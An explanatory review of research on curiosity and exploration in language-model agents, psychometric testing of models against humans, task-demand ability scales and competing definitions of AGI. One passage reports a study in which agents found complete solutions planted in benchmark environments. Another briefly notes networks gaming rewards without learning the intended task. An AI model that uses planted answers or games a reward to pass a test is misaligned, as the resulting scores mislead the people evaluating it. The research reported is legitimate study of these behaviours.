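Around 1990 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber began developing a formula for curiosity in machines. A program learns to predict what it will observe next and receives a reward for observations it predicts badly. This reward is called intrinsic because it comes from the program's own learning and not from a score or a user. It leads the program to seek out whatever it can't yet predict, including things that nobody could predict. The program would watch random static on a television forever, which researchers call the noisy television problem.

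Schmidhuber's solution was to reward the fall in prediction error. The difference shows up with three things a program might watch:

| Source | Error at first | Error after practice | Reward for remaining error | Reward for the fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static on a television | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A learnable puzzle | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| A mastered game | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

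A program rewarded for its prediction errors chooses the static. If it is instead rewarded for reducing those errors, it chooses the puzzle. When the errors stop shrinking, the reward falls to zero and the program moves on. Robots of the kind Oudeyer described in his reply to Lake and colleagues work this way. One part of the software predicts the results of the robot's movements, and another tracks how quickly the errors are shrinking for each kind of movement.

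Learning progress is hard to measure, though. If the error on pure static is 0.93 in one batch of attempts and 0.87 in the next, the program records an improvement of 0.06 that isn't real, which could outweigh slow but real progress elsewhere. A subject that takes months of study before anything makes sense would also look like static at first.

In 2017, Deepak Pathak and three colleagues went back to rewarding prediction error but changed what the program had to predict. They trained a network to look at two successive images from a game and work out which action the player had taken in between. The network needed to represent only what the player's actions affected, so it could ignore things like leaves moving in the wind. The program earned reward for errors in predicting this reduced representation. Without any points from the game, it learned to get through about 30 per cent of the first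 level of Super Mario Bros. In 2018, Pathak and other researchers demonstrated a remaining weakness by putting a television in a maze and giving the program a remote control. The static on the screen now depended on the program's own actions, and the program learned to find its way through the maze much more slowly.

Most language models have no such reward while they work. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), who include Schmidhuber, argue that agents built on them explore at random and that researchers should stop calling this curiosity. They imagine an agent investigating a new material. It could generate many varied hypotheses and test them in any order. Or it could keep several competing hypotheses, work out which experiment would best tell them apart, run that one and update. Only the second procedure counts as curious on their account. They set four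 conditions and suggest a behavioural test for each:

| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| Predicts its surroundings | The agent states what an action will do, and researchers compare this with what happens |
| Learns from what it observes | Its predictions improve more than those of a copy that did not see the observations |
| Acts in order to learn | Among actions equally useful for the task, it prefers the more informative one |
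| Keeps what it has learned | Its predictions stay accurate after a reset that spares its stored notes, but not after one that erases them |

An agent that also chooses its own subject of study would be curious in an open-ended sense. The third condition is close to directed exploration in the horizon task, so human data for it already exist. The fourth condition is more doubtful, because a person with severe amnesia who opens a box to see what is inside is surely curious, even if they forget the contents ten minutes later.

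Amayuelas and colleagues accept that a model can improve its predictions by reading new observations, without any change to its parameters, but they object that its actions don't usually aim at such improvement. The tests could show whether that is true of current models, which can't be inferred beforehand from the fact that their parameters are fixed.

### Exploration under instructions

In most experiments on language models, researchers tell the models what to find out or achieve. In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave several models two slot-machine games that people had already played and told the models to win as much as possible. In the simpler game, which had two machines whose average payouts never changed, models that answered immediately chose more randomly than the 45 human players and did less directed exploration.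 Reasoning before each choice made the models more like people. On its high reasoning setting, OpenAI's o3-mini did more directed exploration and less random exploration than people.

The harder game had four machines whose average payouts drifted over 300 rounds, so players had to recheck machines they had neglected. Here the models' directed exploration stayed well below that of the 31 human players, even when the models reasoned first.

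Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, tested exploration without a reward. Players had four objects and a machine that switched on for some combinations of them. They could test any combination as often as they liked before naming the objects that mattered and the rule. Under the easier rule, any one of the objects that mattered was enough to switch the machine on, while the harder rule required all of them.

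| Player | Solved, harder rule | Solved, easier rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

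Samiei and colleagues emphasise that the models did worse than the best human explorers on the harder rule, but that comparison group had six people, and GPT-5 did better than the ordinary participants. When GPT-5 solved the harder rule, it had used 10.4 tests on average, compared with 11.2 for people. An ideal test halves the number of remaining answers, so about five would have been enough to find the right one among 32. People and GPT-5 both used about twice that many.

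Adults may also be the wrong standard for this task. Preschoolers sometimes do better than adults on the harder rule, because adults tend to assume one cause is enough. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that language models share the adults' bias and lack young children's openness to both rules.

*Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models discover when asked to explore freely. Each model had up to 100 steps in simulated households, science laboratories and crafting games, and its score was the percentage of important places, objects and possible actions it discovered. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89.5 per cent, GPT-4.1 49.3 per cent and the small model Qwen3-4B 28.5 per cent. After Qwen3-4B trained on completing tasks in these worlds, its score fell to 18.8 per cent. Training that rewards only success may therefore discourage exploration,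 at least in small models.

The discoveries were useful when exploration was thorough. A fixed agent that received Claude's notes before starting a task succeeded 8.6 percentage points more often, while notes from the untrained Qwen3-4B made it perform slightly worse. Ye and colleagues did not test people, so nobody knows what a human explorer would find in 100 steps. A system can also score well on coverage by opening every cupboard in order, which takes diligence more than curiosity.

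*What Would You Ask When You First Saw a²+b²=c²?* (2024) found that models were good at producing relevant questions about a statement when told to. A more revealing test is to make a statement and see whether the model asks anything. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) does this and counts only questions that seek information. If the statement is about Brazilian football, asking which traditions are popular counts, but replying that the chanting and dancing are intriguing does not. This rule is sensible because models have read millions of expressions of interest and could imitate them without being curious.

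### Exploration without instructions

Researchers have found it hard to observe what models do without being told to explore, because an agent needs some prompt to start. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each with a prompt saying they had no task and could do what they wanted. GPT-5 and o3 started projects in every run, and Claude Opus 4.1 always turned to philosophical questions about its own nature. One o3 agent studied how ants find food, designed an algorithm based on it, and looked for bugs in code it could not run.

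But the prompt also described the model as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. The models also had little to discover, since their only outside source of information was a human operator. Claude Sonnet 4 messaged the operator about eight times per run, and o3 less than once.

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put thirteen copies of an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 on separate simulated islands for 30 hours, with twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and no assigned goal. The agents built towers, invented sports and ran experiments. One tested whether a block thrown in mid-jump would go higher than one thrown from the ground, and recorded the answer. Afterwards the agents generally did better than newcomers on tasks such as building a tall tower. When the researchers deleted the notes on a technique, performance fell on the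 task that needed it, so the agents had retained something they learned.

A file described these agents as curious, easily bored and interested in learning, but they did not always act that way. From its fifteenth hour, the agent that had tested mid-air throws laid out a different pattern on the ground every hour, first shapes and then constellations. Another spent most of its time making patterns and never climbed onto a raised platform. A learner driven by progress should have tired of patterns once it could make them reliably.

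*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison with people. Players chose which of six potions to make, picked ingredients in order and saw whether the recipe had worked. After 144 free choices, they took a surprise test on all six potions. The 175 human participants earned nothing extra for learning recipes.

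People succeeded on 40 per cent of their attempts in the free phase and 64 per cent on the test. They spread their choices widely, with an average entropy of 1.67, compared with 1.79 (ln 6) for choosing all six potions equally often. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people in the free phase but did worse on the test, because they tended to find a recipe that worked and keep making it. Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly all the recipes. Telling GPT-5 and Gemini to behave like human participants made little difference overall, and step-by-step reasoning only partly closed GPT-5's gap between the free phase and the test.

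Repeating a successful recipe makes sense if a player thinks the aim is to succeed as often as possible. GPT-5 may have interpreted the game that way, and it was running with minimal reasoning. The result still matters because people given the same freedom mostly used it to learn.

In a different kind of experiment, researchers give an agent a task and leave something unexpected for it to find. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions in the environments of three agent benchmarks. In more than 90 per cent of attempts on one benchmark, which covers everyday tasks such as managing email, agents saw a description of a command that would return the full solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7 per cent. On a set of computer-terminal tasks, agents came across the solution in about 80 per cent of attempts and opened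 or ran it in 37 to 50 per cent.

An agent might ignore a planted solution out of honesty rather than a lack of curiosity, like a student who leaves an answer key closed. However, another model that read the agents' reasoning found no case of an agent avoiding the solution out of suspicion, and most agents that ignored the solution never mentioned it. People also miss things, as in a 1999 experiment where about half of those counting basketball passes in a video failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit. Without human scores on the planted solutions, the agents' results show a weakness, but not how far below people it puts them.

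More reasoning helped one model, gpt-oss-120b, raising its use of the solution on the terminal tasks from 11 to 37 per cent. Instructions to investigate every discovered file also helped, but even with the best settings the agents ignored most solutions. These models are all older than the ones that mastered ARC-AGI-3, which requires exploration but is scored on efficiency. Newer models may do better here too, although on ARC-AGI-3 they are prompted to win.

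### Ability or disposition

Neither of the two main ten-part test batteries, by Hendrycks and colleagues and by Burnell and colleagues, has a component called curiosity. There is a good argument for leaving it out, because curiosity is a disposition (what someone tends to do) rather than an ability (what they can do). A student who finds geology dull may still pass the exam. Psychologists usually measure general curiosity with a personality questionnaire, not an intelligence test, and Burnell and colleagues deliberately leave dispositions out of their framework.

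Many users would also prefer a machine without much curiosity. In *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026), people comparing replies often preferred direct answers over curious questions, although the questions made them more eager to continue. A bookkeeping agent that read personnel files out of curiosity might alarm a company.

*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) makes the opposite case, based on what learning requires. It extends Oudeyer's objection that engineers set a system's objectives, adding that they also choose its training data and the order of its training. Once the model is in use, it learns "essentially nothing". A child with a new toy can try things at random, copy a friend, follow instructions or imagine other uses, and switches between these without help. The paper argues that, since no training set can cover a world that keeps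 changing, a system that depends on people to choose its lessons doesn't learn autonomously. It proposes adding a controller that monitors signals such as uncertainty and learning gains and decides when to explore, watch or act.

The experiment by Samiei and colleagues offers some supporting evidence from people. Under the harder rule, participants who chose their own tests identified the right objects 69 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for those who watched the same tests and saw the results.

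"Essentially nothing" is too strong for an agent with lasting notes, since Cloos and colleagues showed that such agents improve with experience. But the main point of Dupoux and colleagues still holds if it is about the skill of choosing what to learn. Someone who spends a year on the wrong questions has chosen badly, however keen they were. A definition of general intelligence could include that skill without specifying how strongly a system is inclined to use it.

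A system that explores well when asked can choose informative actions, but this doesn't show that it would explore unasked. Failure to explore without a request is harder to interpret, because the system may lack the skill, lack the inclination or assume that it should do only its assigned task. Comparing the same system with and without a request helps to separate these explanations. The agents that ignored planted solutions even after being told to investigate probably lacked more than motivation.

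The content of the request also matters. Evolution gave people their curiosity, so it seems unfair to disqualify a system because its developers gave it a general inclination to be curious, through training or a line in a prompt. Dupoux and colleagues would build their controller's basic rules in from the start. An instruction to find out how a particular machine works is different, because it gives the system the question to investigate.

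A fairer test could extend the potion game. People and machines would do an easy job in an unfamiliar place, with time to spare, and then take a surprise test on things they didn't need to know for the job. Other groups would do the same after being asked to explore. The scores of the groups that were asked would measure skill at exploring, and the difference between the asked and unasked groups would indicate how much people and machines each depend on being asked. A developer could still train a model to expect surprise tests, in which case it would be exploring to prepare for the test.

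## Whether human tests measure the same thing in machines

A person who remembers extra details out of curiosity and a model that remembers them because it learned in training to expect surprise tests would get the same score for different reasons. Psychologists face a similar problem whenever they give a test to a new group of people, for example after translating it. They use a formal condition to decide whether they can compare two groups' scores.

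### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance if test-takers with the same level of the construct have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, apply this condition to language models, using the definition that the psychometrician William Meredith published in 1993:

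F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here X is the score, ξ is the level of the construct, g is the group and F is the distribution of scores. One group may still score higher on average because its members have more of the ability. The definition only rules out differences in the distribution of scores between equally able members of different groups.

To check for invariance, psychologists often assume that scores rise with the construct in a straight line, X = α + λξ + ε, where ε is random error, and compare α and λ between the groups. Suppose ξ is working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it, and X is digit span. The figures in this table are invented:

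| Test-taker | Average span with average working memory | Average span with working memory one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|---|
| Adults hearing digits in their first language | 7 | 8 |
| Adults hearing digits in a language they learned late | 6 | 7 |
| Language models with room for 100,000 digits | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The adults who learned the language late have a lower α but the same λ, so digit span still ranks them correctly among themselves but underestimates their memory by one digit relative to native speakers. For the language models, λ is zero. They can repeat whatever fits in their text buffer, the input they can read at once, so two models with the same buffer get the same score even if one is much better at using what it has read.

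A claim that a machine reaches the 90th percentile of adults places the machine's score on a scale made from people's scores, so the claim is valid only if both α and λ match.

Researchers could confirm what drives the models' span by cutting the buffer to 50 digits and repeating the test. The span would fall to 50 with nothing else about the models changed. Sühr and colleagues point out that psychologists can rarely intervene so directly in people.

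Burnell and colleagues would still count the buffer as memory. They ask how well a system keeps track of information, not how it does so, because "short-term memory" and "long-term memory" refer to brain mechanisms that machines may lack. By their definition, the long span is a real achievement. But it doesn't support the conclusions psychologists draw from digit span in people, who tend to reason better if they can hold more in mind.

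### Tests of personality and attitudes

Sühr and colleagues compare giving a language model a human test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. A reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead. They argue that researchers should stop treating scores on human tests as evidence of human traits in machines and develop tests for machines instead.

Sühr and colleagues' main demonstration uses a statement from a personality questionnaire, in which people rate how inventive they are. Among 470 people, the statement had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so open-mindedness explained 0.60², or 36 per cent, of the variation in their answers. When GPT-4 answered the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25, so open-mindedness explained only about 6 per cent. In GPT-4's answers, the statement was almost as strongly related to neuroticism.

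This evidence is weaker than it looks because the 470 people had different personalities, whereas 100 runs of one model differ mainly by chance. If one person answered the questionnaire 100 times, their open-mindedness would hardly change, so it would explain almost none of the variation in their answers either. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable, but they had also asked models to play different characters and still found no invariance. Their earlier paper, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), concluded that either models don't have human personalities or the tests measure something else in them.

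They argue more convincingly that a human-looking average proves little. Questionnaires include reversed statements, so that agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers a person's score for extraversion. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to both "I am outgoing" and "I am quiet" contradicts itself, scoring 4 on the first and, after reversal, 2 on the second. Yet its average of 3 is within the range of human averages, which was 2.89 to 3.66 across the five traits in one sample.

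In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and compared the scores with the models' behaviour. When the researchers reworded the statements, most models were about as consistent as a group of 150 Americans. But many models changed their answers when the options appeared in reverse order, which has little effect on people. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19 per cent of its answers on the sexism questionnaire after this change.

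Scores on the questionnaires correlated with one another roughly as psychologists would expect. Models that scored higher for sexism tended to score higher for racism (0.47), and those that scored higher for valuing fairness tended to score lower for hostile sexism (−0.37). With only 17 models, though, unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least as strong as −0.37 about one time in seven.

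Jung and colleagues had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and give advice on moral dilemmas. The models' questionnaire scores correlated weakly or negatively with their behaviour on these tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low for sexism but often described women in its letters with stereotypically feminine words like "warm" and "generous". A direct question about women may trigger a model's safety training when a request for a letter doesn't. Jung and colleagues used only one task for each trait, so other tasks might have matched the questionnaires better. Even so, someone who used these questionnaires to choose a model for these tasks could easily have chosen a biased one.

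Both studies concern traits rather than abilities. A trait questionnaire asks test-takers to describe themselves, and they can be wrong or say what they think is expected. An ability test has them perform a task, such as solving an equation, so the result doesn't depend on self-description. But a model that solves the equation may still lack the wider ability that the test is supposed to measure.

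### What is known about tests of ability

Studies that check for invariance between people and language models on an ability test are hard to find, but several have examined part of the question. They use item response theory, which describes each question separately. In its simplest form, a test-taker of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

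A test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering it correctly. If the same question is one unit harder for another group, equally able members of that group have a 27 per cent chance. Psychologists call such a difference between groups differential item functioning.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) examined whether test questions function differently when language models answer them in different languages. Compared with English, an average of 48 per cent of questions functioned differently on a test of school mathematics, and 32 per cent on a test of general knowledge. The average shift across both tests was equivalent to about 22 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer. The study included no people, but it shows that translation alone can change how well a question indicates a model's ability.

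*Psychometric Alignment* (2024) proposes comparing models with people by estimating how difficult each question is for each group and correlating the two sets of difficulties. If 90, 60 and 30 per cent of people answer three questions correctly, and 30, 60 and 90 per cent of models do, both groups average 60 per cent, but the easiest question for people is the hardest for models. In simulations, the correlation fell as more questions functioned differently for the two groups, even when the groups were about equally able.

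Even if questions were similarly hard for people and models, that would not establish invariance. *Predicting Human Psychometric Properties Using Computational Language Models* (2022) found that models' answers to questions about language could predict some of the questions' properties for human test-takers, but not how strongly success on one question correlates with success on the rest of the test, which is close to what a loading measures. Those models are now very old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

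Earlier results also suggest that abilities correlate differently in machines than in people. GPT-4o did better than nearly everyone on the working-memory part of the Wechsler test, but the later GPT-5 got less than half marks for working memory in the AGI score. The two batteries use different tasks, but people who do well on one such task usually do well on others. A model's working-memory score may therefore depend on the choice of task much more than a person's does.

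### Failing with the ability and passing without it

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge behind an ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. A tired speaker may stumble over a sentence without having forgotten any grammar. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers often neglect this distinction when they compare people with machines, and that they should make "species-fair" comparisons, which first equate superficial constraints on the two.

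In image recognition, tiny alterations can make a network mislabel a picture that people still recognise. Many experiments on this let people look for as long as they liked. In 2018 researchers gave people less than a tenth of a second, and alterations designed to fool networks pushed them towards the same mistakes. The difference between people and networks had therefore come partly from the viewing conditions.

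Language tests have the same problem. In one comparison, people seemed to handle deeply nested sentences better than language models did, but only the people had received training for the task. When Andrew Lampinen gave a larger model a few examples first, it did better than the people. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* also cites work by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank, who showed that extra demands in a test can hide a model's abilities. A small model might show some grammatical knowledge by assigning a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one, yet answer wrongly when asked which is grammatical.

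A model can also pass a test without having the ability it is meant to measure. The best-known cause is contamination, where test questions or close copies of them were in the model's training data. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 40 of 100 questions and can solve half of the other 60. It scores 70 per cent, but would score only 50 without the memorised answers. Researchers can check for contamination by writing new questions, but a lower score on those might only mean that they are harder. Giving both sets to people helps to show whether they are. If people score 65 per cent on each set and the model drops from 70 to 50, contamination is the more likely explanation.

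Even an uncontaminated test may allow a shortcut that its designers didn't notice. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, trained a network to tell closed outlines from open ones, which it did very accurately. A network that could only use small patches of each image also did well. Local clues were therefore enough to solve much of the task, although people naturally assume that it requires seeing the outline as a whole.

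Researchers who look for such shortcuts in machines should also look for them in people. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, warns against "anthropofabulation", his word for judging other minds against an exaggerated idea of human competence. He notes that psychologists who study animals have long guarded against seeing human abilities where there are none, and have more recently recognised the opposite mistake. People often can't explain their own decisions, and they game incentives, much as critics fault neural networks for being opaque and for finding ways to get a reward without learning the intended task.

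Buckner's reply to the criticism that networks need too much data is less complete. He argues that people learn from more examples than common sense suggests. But by his own figures, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played more than 100 million games against itself, while its human opponent Lee Sedol could not have played more than 50,000 in his lifetime. To close that gap, people would have to get the equivalent of 2,000 games from each one they played. The warning is still a good reason to give people the same test, as it was when most students failed to transfer the fortress solution to the tumour problem.

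### A model or a whole system

The test-taker can be a model alone or a model with its tools, memory and harness, and GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the choice can matter. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system because that is what people will actually use. They also point out that companies often don't disclose how their products work inside, so outsiders may be unable to separate the model from the rest, and that the human brain also consists of connected parts with different functions.

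They admit this is awkward, because if intelligence belongs to the system, the intelligence credited to a model depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. One solution is to attach the score to the exact combination of model and software tested. "Astra with the developer's adapter" and "Astra with the standard harness" would then get separate scores, and neither would apply to Astra in general.

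Confusing the two can lead to false predictions. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, imagines a model that answers 90 per cent of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts. A product built on the model has to find the texts itself, and the lawyers who check its memos catch 99 per cent of invented citations. If the search misses an important case 20 per cent of the time and nobody checks for omissions, a fifth of the final memos are defective. Neither the 90 nor the 99 per cent figure reflects these omissions, because the benchmark didn't test the search and the lawyers were looking for a different kind of error.

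A better model can even lead to worse finished work. Suppose reviewers catch every invented citation but only a quarter of omitted cases:

| | Higher-scoring model | Lower-scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citations per 100 drafts | 2 | 36 |
| Omitted cases per 100 drafts | 8 | 4 |
| Errors left after review | 6 | 3 |

The reviewers catch 41 of the two models' 50 errors, or 82 per cent. Applying that average to each model would predict about 2 remaining errors for the higher-scoring model and 7 for the lower-scoring one, but more errors actually remain for the higher-scoring model. An employer can avoid this problem by counting the errors in each product's final memos, although the result won't show whether either model has a general ability to reason about law.

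### Scales based on what a task demands

Human tests get their scales from the people who took them. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, instead build scales from the tasks. They wrote rules for rating a question's demands on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven of the scales cover cognitive demands, such as logical reasoning or understanding other minds, and five cover kinds of knowledge. Zhou and colleagues left out working memory and processing speed because they think these human constructs reveal little about AI systems. Prunty and colleagues later used a similar method to match AI systems with jobs.

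The other two scales measure what makes a question harder without requiring more of an ability. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need for the task. A model that gets 95 per cent of simple sums right will get ten in a row right only about 60 per cent of the time, although no sum is harder than the others. Atypicality is how unlikely a question is to have appeared in books or online. If a model does much worse on unusual questions with otherwise equal demands, familiarity may have inflated its score on the common ones. Zhou and colleagues also recorded how hard each answer was to guess.

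GPT-4o rated the demands of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed closely with those of five people on a sample. To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, for example, Zhou and colleagues took the questions whose other demands were no higher than their demand for that knowledge, and plotted the model's success rate against the level of that demand. They defined the model's ability as the level at which it would succeed half the time, which was 4.3 for Llama 3.1 405B.

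That model answered 62 per cent of the selected questions correctly. Adding many copies of the hardest questions would lower its accuracy to below 40 per cent, but its ability score would stay at 4.3. The ability score also doesn't depend on how other models perform, so researchers don't have to decide which models would make a representative sample.

The method still relies on an assumption much like invariance. The *ADELE technical blog* describes a moderate set of basic capabilities that people, animals and machines may have to different degrees. The scales can compare them only if a higher rating means a harder question for all three. Zhou and colleagues found that models' success generally fell as demands rose, but the relationship was much weaker on some scales, such as knowledge of social science.

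### Predicting performance on new tasks

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether they could use the ratings to predict which questions a model would get right. For each of 15 models, they trained a simple program on the ratings and the model's results. They scored the programs the same way as metacognitive sensitivity. Each score was based on pairs of questions, one that the model got right and one that it got wrong, and was the share of pairs in which the program predicted a higher chance of success for the question the model got right.

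The share was about 84 per cent when the programs had trained on questions from the same tasks, 81 per cent for new tasks and 75 per cent for new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions matched the programs on familiar tasks but did slightly worse on new tasks (79 per cent) and much worse on new benchmarks. The ratings therefore captured information that helps predict results on unfamiliar questions.

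The predictions were less accurate on new benchmarks, mainly for reasoning models, which are closest to today's systems. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was the most accurate model in the study and succeeded fairly often even on the hardest questions. Researchers would need harder questions to learn where a current model fails. They would also need other kinds of task, since the study used only written questions, none of which involved weeks of work or dealing with a client.

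Comparing models with each other requires less than this. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks rank models well, and cite a study in which researchers recreated two well-known image tests. The models' accuracy changed, but their order stayed much the same. This stability depends on the models having learned from the same data, but people learn from very different experience. A machine that outscores people on one test may therefore not outscore them on another.

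Prediction doesn't require invariance either. A score that reliably forecasts how a system will do on an employer's tasks is useful to the employer even if it measures something different in people. But a claim that the system has a human level of reasoning needs human scores, and Zhou and colleagues have none on their scales. If researchers gave the same questions to a representative sample of adults, they could see whether the ratings predict people's success as well as they predict models', and find the level at which half of adults succeed.

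## Why machine learning has no agreed criterion for AGI

If a machine passed that level on every scale, many people in machine learning would still not call it an artificial general intelligence (AGI), because they don't define the term by comparing mental abilities. Some define it by how much paid work a system can do, and others by how well it performs over a wide range of tasks. In one older tradition, the criterion is how much reward a system can earn in any environment, and in another it is how well the system adapts when time and knowledge are short.

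### Work and profit

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This ties the term to something most people care about, but doesn't specify how to measure "most". If a system outperforms people in office jobs that employ 40 per cent of a country's workers and pay 60 per cent of its wages, it can do most of the work measured by pay, but not by the number of workers. The result may also change over time, because the price of work tends to fall once machines can do it cheaply, and that work then makes up a smaller share of the economy's valuable work.

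*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 proposal for auditing definitions of AGI, objects that economic value isn't a mental ability. An employer may replace a worker with a machine that is worse at the job but much cheaper, and a machine may match people at things nobody is paid to do.

In December 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a purely financial definition of AGI. OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profits, the maximum due to its earliest investors. A court could judge this more easily than performance at "most economically valuable work". But profit depends on competition as well as ability, so a very capable general system might earn less than $100 billion if rivals sold something equally good. A narrow program for choosing advertisements might also earn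 that much without being able to do anything else.

### Levels of performance and breadth

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues published in 2023, grades systems instead of setting one threshold. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" system reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" system beats everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. The framework rated the protein-folding program AlphaFold as superhuman narrow AI and ChatGPT as emerging general AI.

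Morris and colleagues treat autonomy separately because users partly decide how much a system does unsupervised. They think "competent AGI" is closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

They described what a good set of tests would need but did not supply one. To earn a rating, a general system has to reach that level on most of a wide range of tasks, so its rating depends on which tasks are included. For example, a system that matches the median skilled adult on 60 of 100 office tasks is rated competent. If someone adds 30 tasks that require months of getting to know a client, and the system fails them all, its score falls to 60 of 130, or 46 per cent, and it is no longer rated competent.

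### Reward in every computable environment

Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI and later co-wrote the levels paper, had earlier tried to do without a list of tasks. In 2007 he and Marcus Hutter, having collected about 70 definitions of intelligence, summed them up as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

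Here π is the agent, the person or machine being measured, and μ is an environment, such as a maze or a market. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate. K(μ) is the environment's algorithmic complexity (the length in bits of its shortest program), and each additional bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

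The formula does not refer to people or jobs, so in principle it could rank an octopus, a chess program and an alien. It sets no threshold for human-level intelligence. The average person's score could serve as one, but nobody can calculate it because K, like the complexity in Chollet's formula, cannot be computed. In 2010, José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe designed a practical test based on a similar idea, using randomly generated interactive environments.

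A deeper problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in (formally, the reference machine). Suppose the only environments are a maze and a market. One agent earns 0.8 in the maze and 0.2 in the market, and another earns the reverse. If the maze takes 2 bits to describe in the chosen language and the market takes 4, their weights are 1/4 and 1/16, so the maze specialist scores 0.21 and the market specialist 0.10. In a language where the maze takes 4 bits and the market takes 2, the ranking reverses.

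The length of the shortest program for an environment differs between any two general-purpose languages by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between them. This difference hardly matters for very long programs, but 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that an unlucky choice of language, or reference machine, can make even Hutter's theoretically ideal agent do badly, and concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

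### Adaptation with limited resources

Hutter's ideal agent has unlimited computing power, which the AGI researcher Pei Wang thinks removes the reason for having intelligence. Since the 1990s he has defined intelligence as the capacity to adapt to one's environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. In his account, an intelligent system has limited memory and processing power, works under time pressure, and has to accept tasks it knows too little about. By this definition, a program that sorts lists by a fixed method isn't intelligent, however useful it is, because it always has the knowledge and resources it needs.

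In a 2025 overview of the field, Michael Timothy Bennett also defines intelligence as adaptation and describes AGI as an "artificial scientist". A scientist has to decide what to investigate, run experiments and revise beliefs on limited evidence. Bennett argues that the main bottlenecks are now the amounts of data and energy that systems need. Under OpenAI's charter, by contrast, energy use matters only through its cost.

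Neither Wang's definition nor Bennett's includes a score or a threshold. A researcher could use them to explain why one system is more intelligent than another, but not to determine whether a particular system has reached AGI.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that most people's threshold would be crossed by Astra, the model before it, or the one after it. He recalled that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI.

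In September, three days after the release, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", but he didn't define AGI. He had made a similar claim in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how soon AI could build a technology company worth $1 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that Huang answered, "I think we've achieved AGI", and added that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable. Few researchers would accept Fridman's definition, but someone could at least check whether such a company exists.

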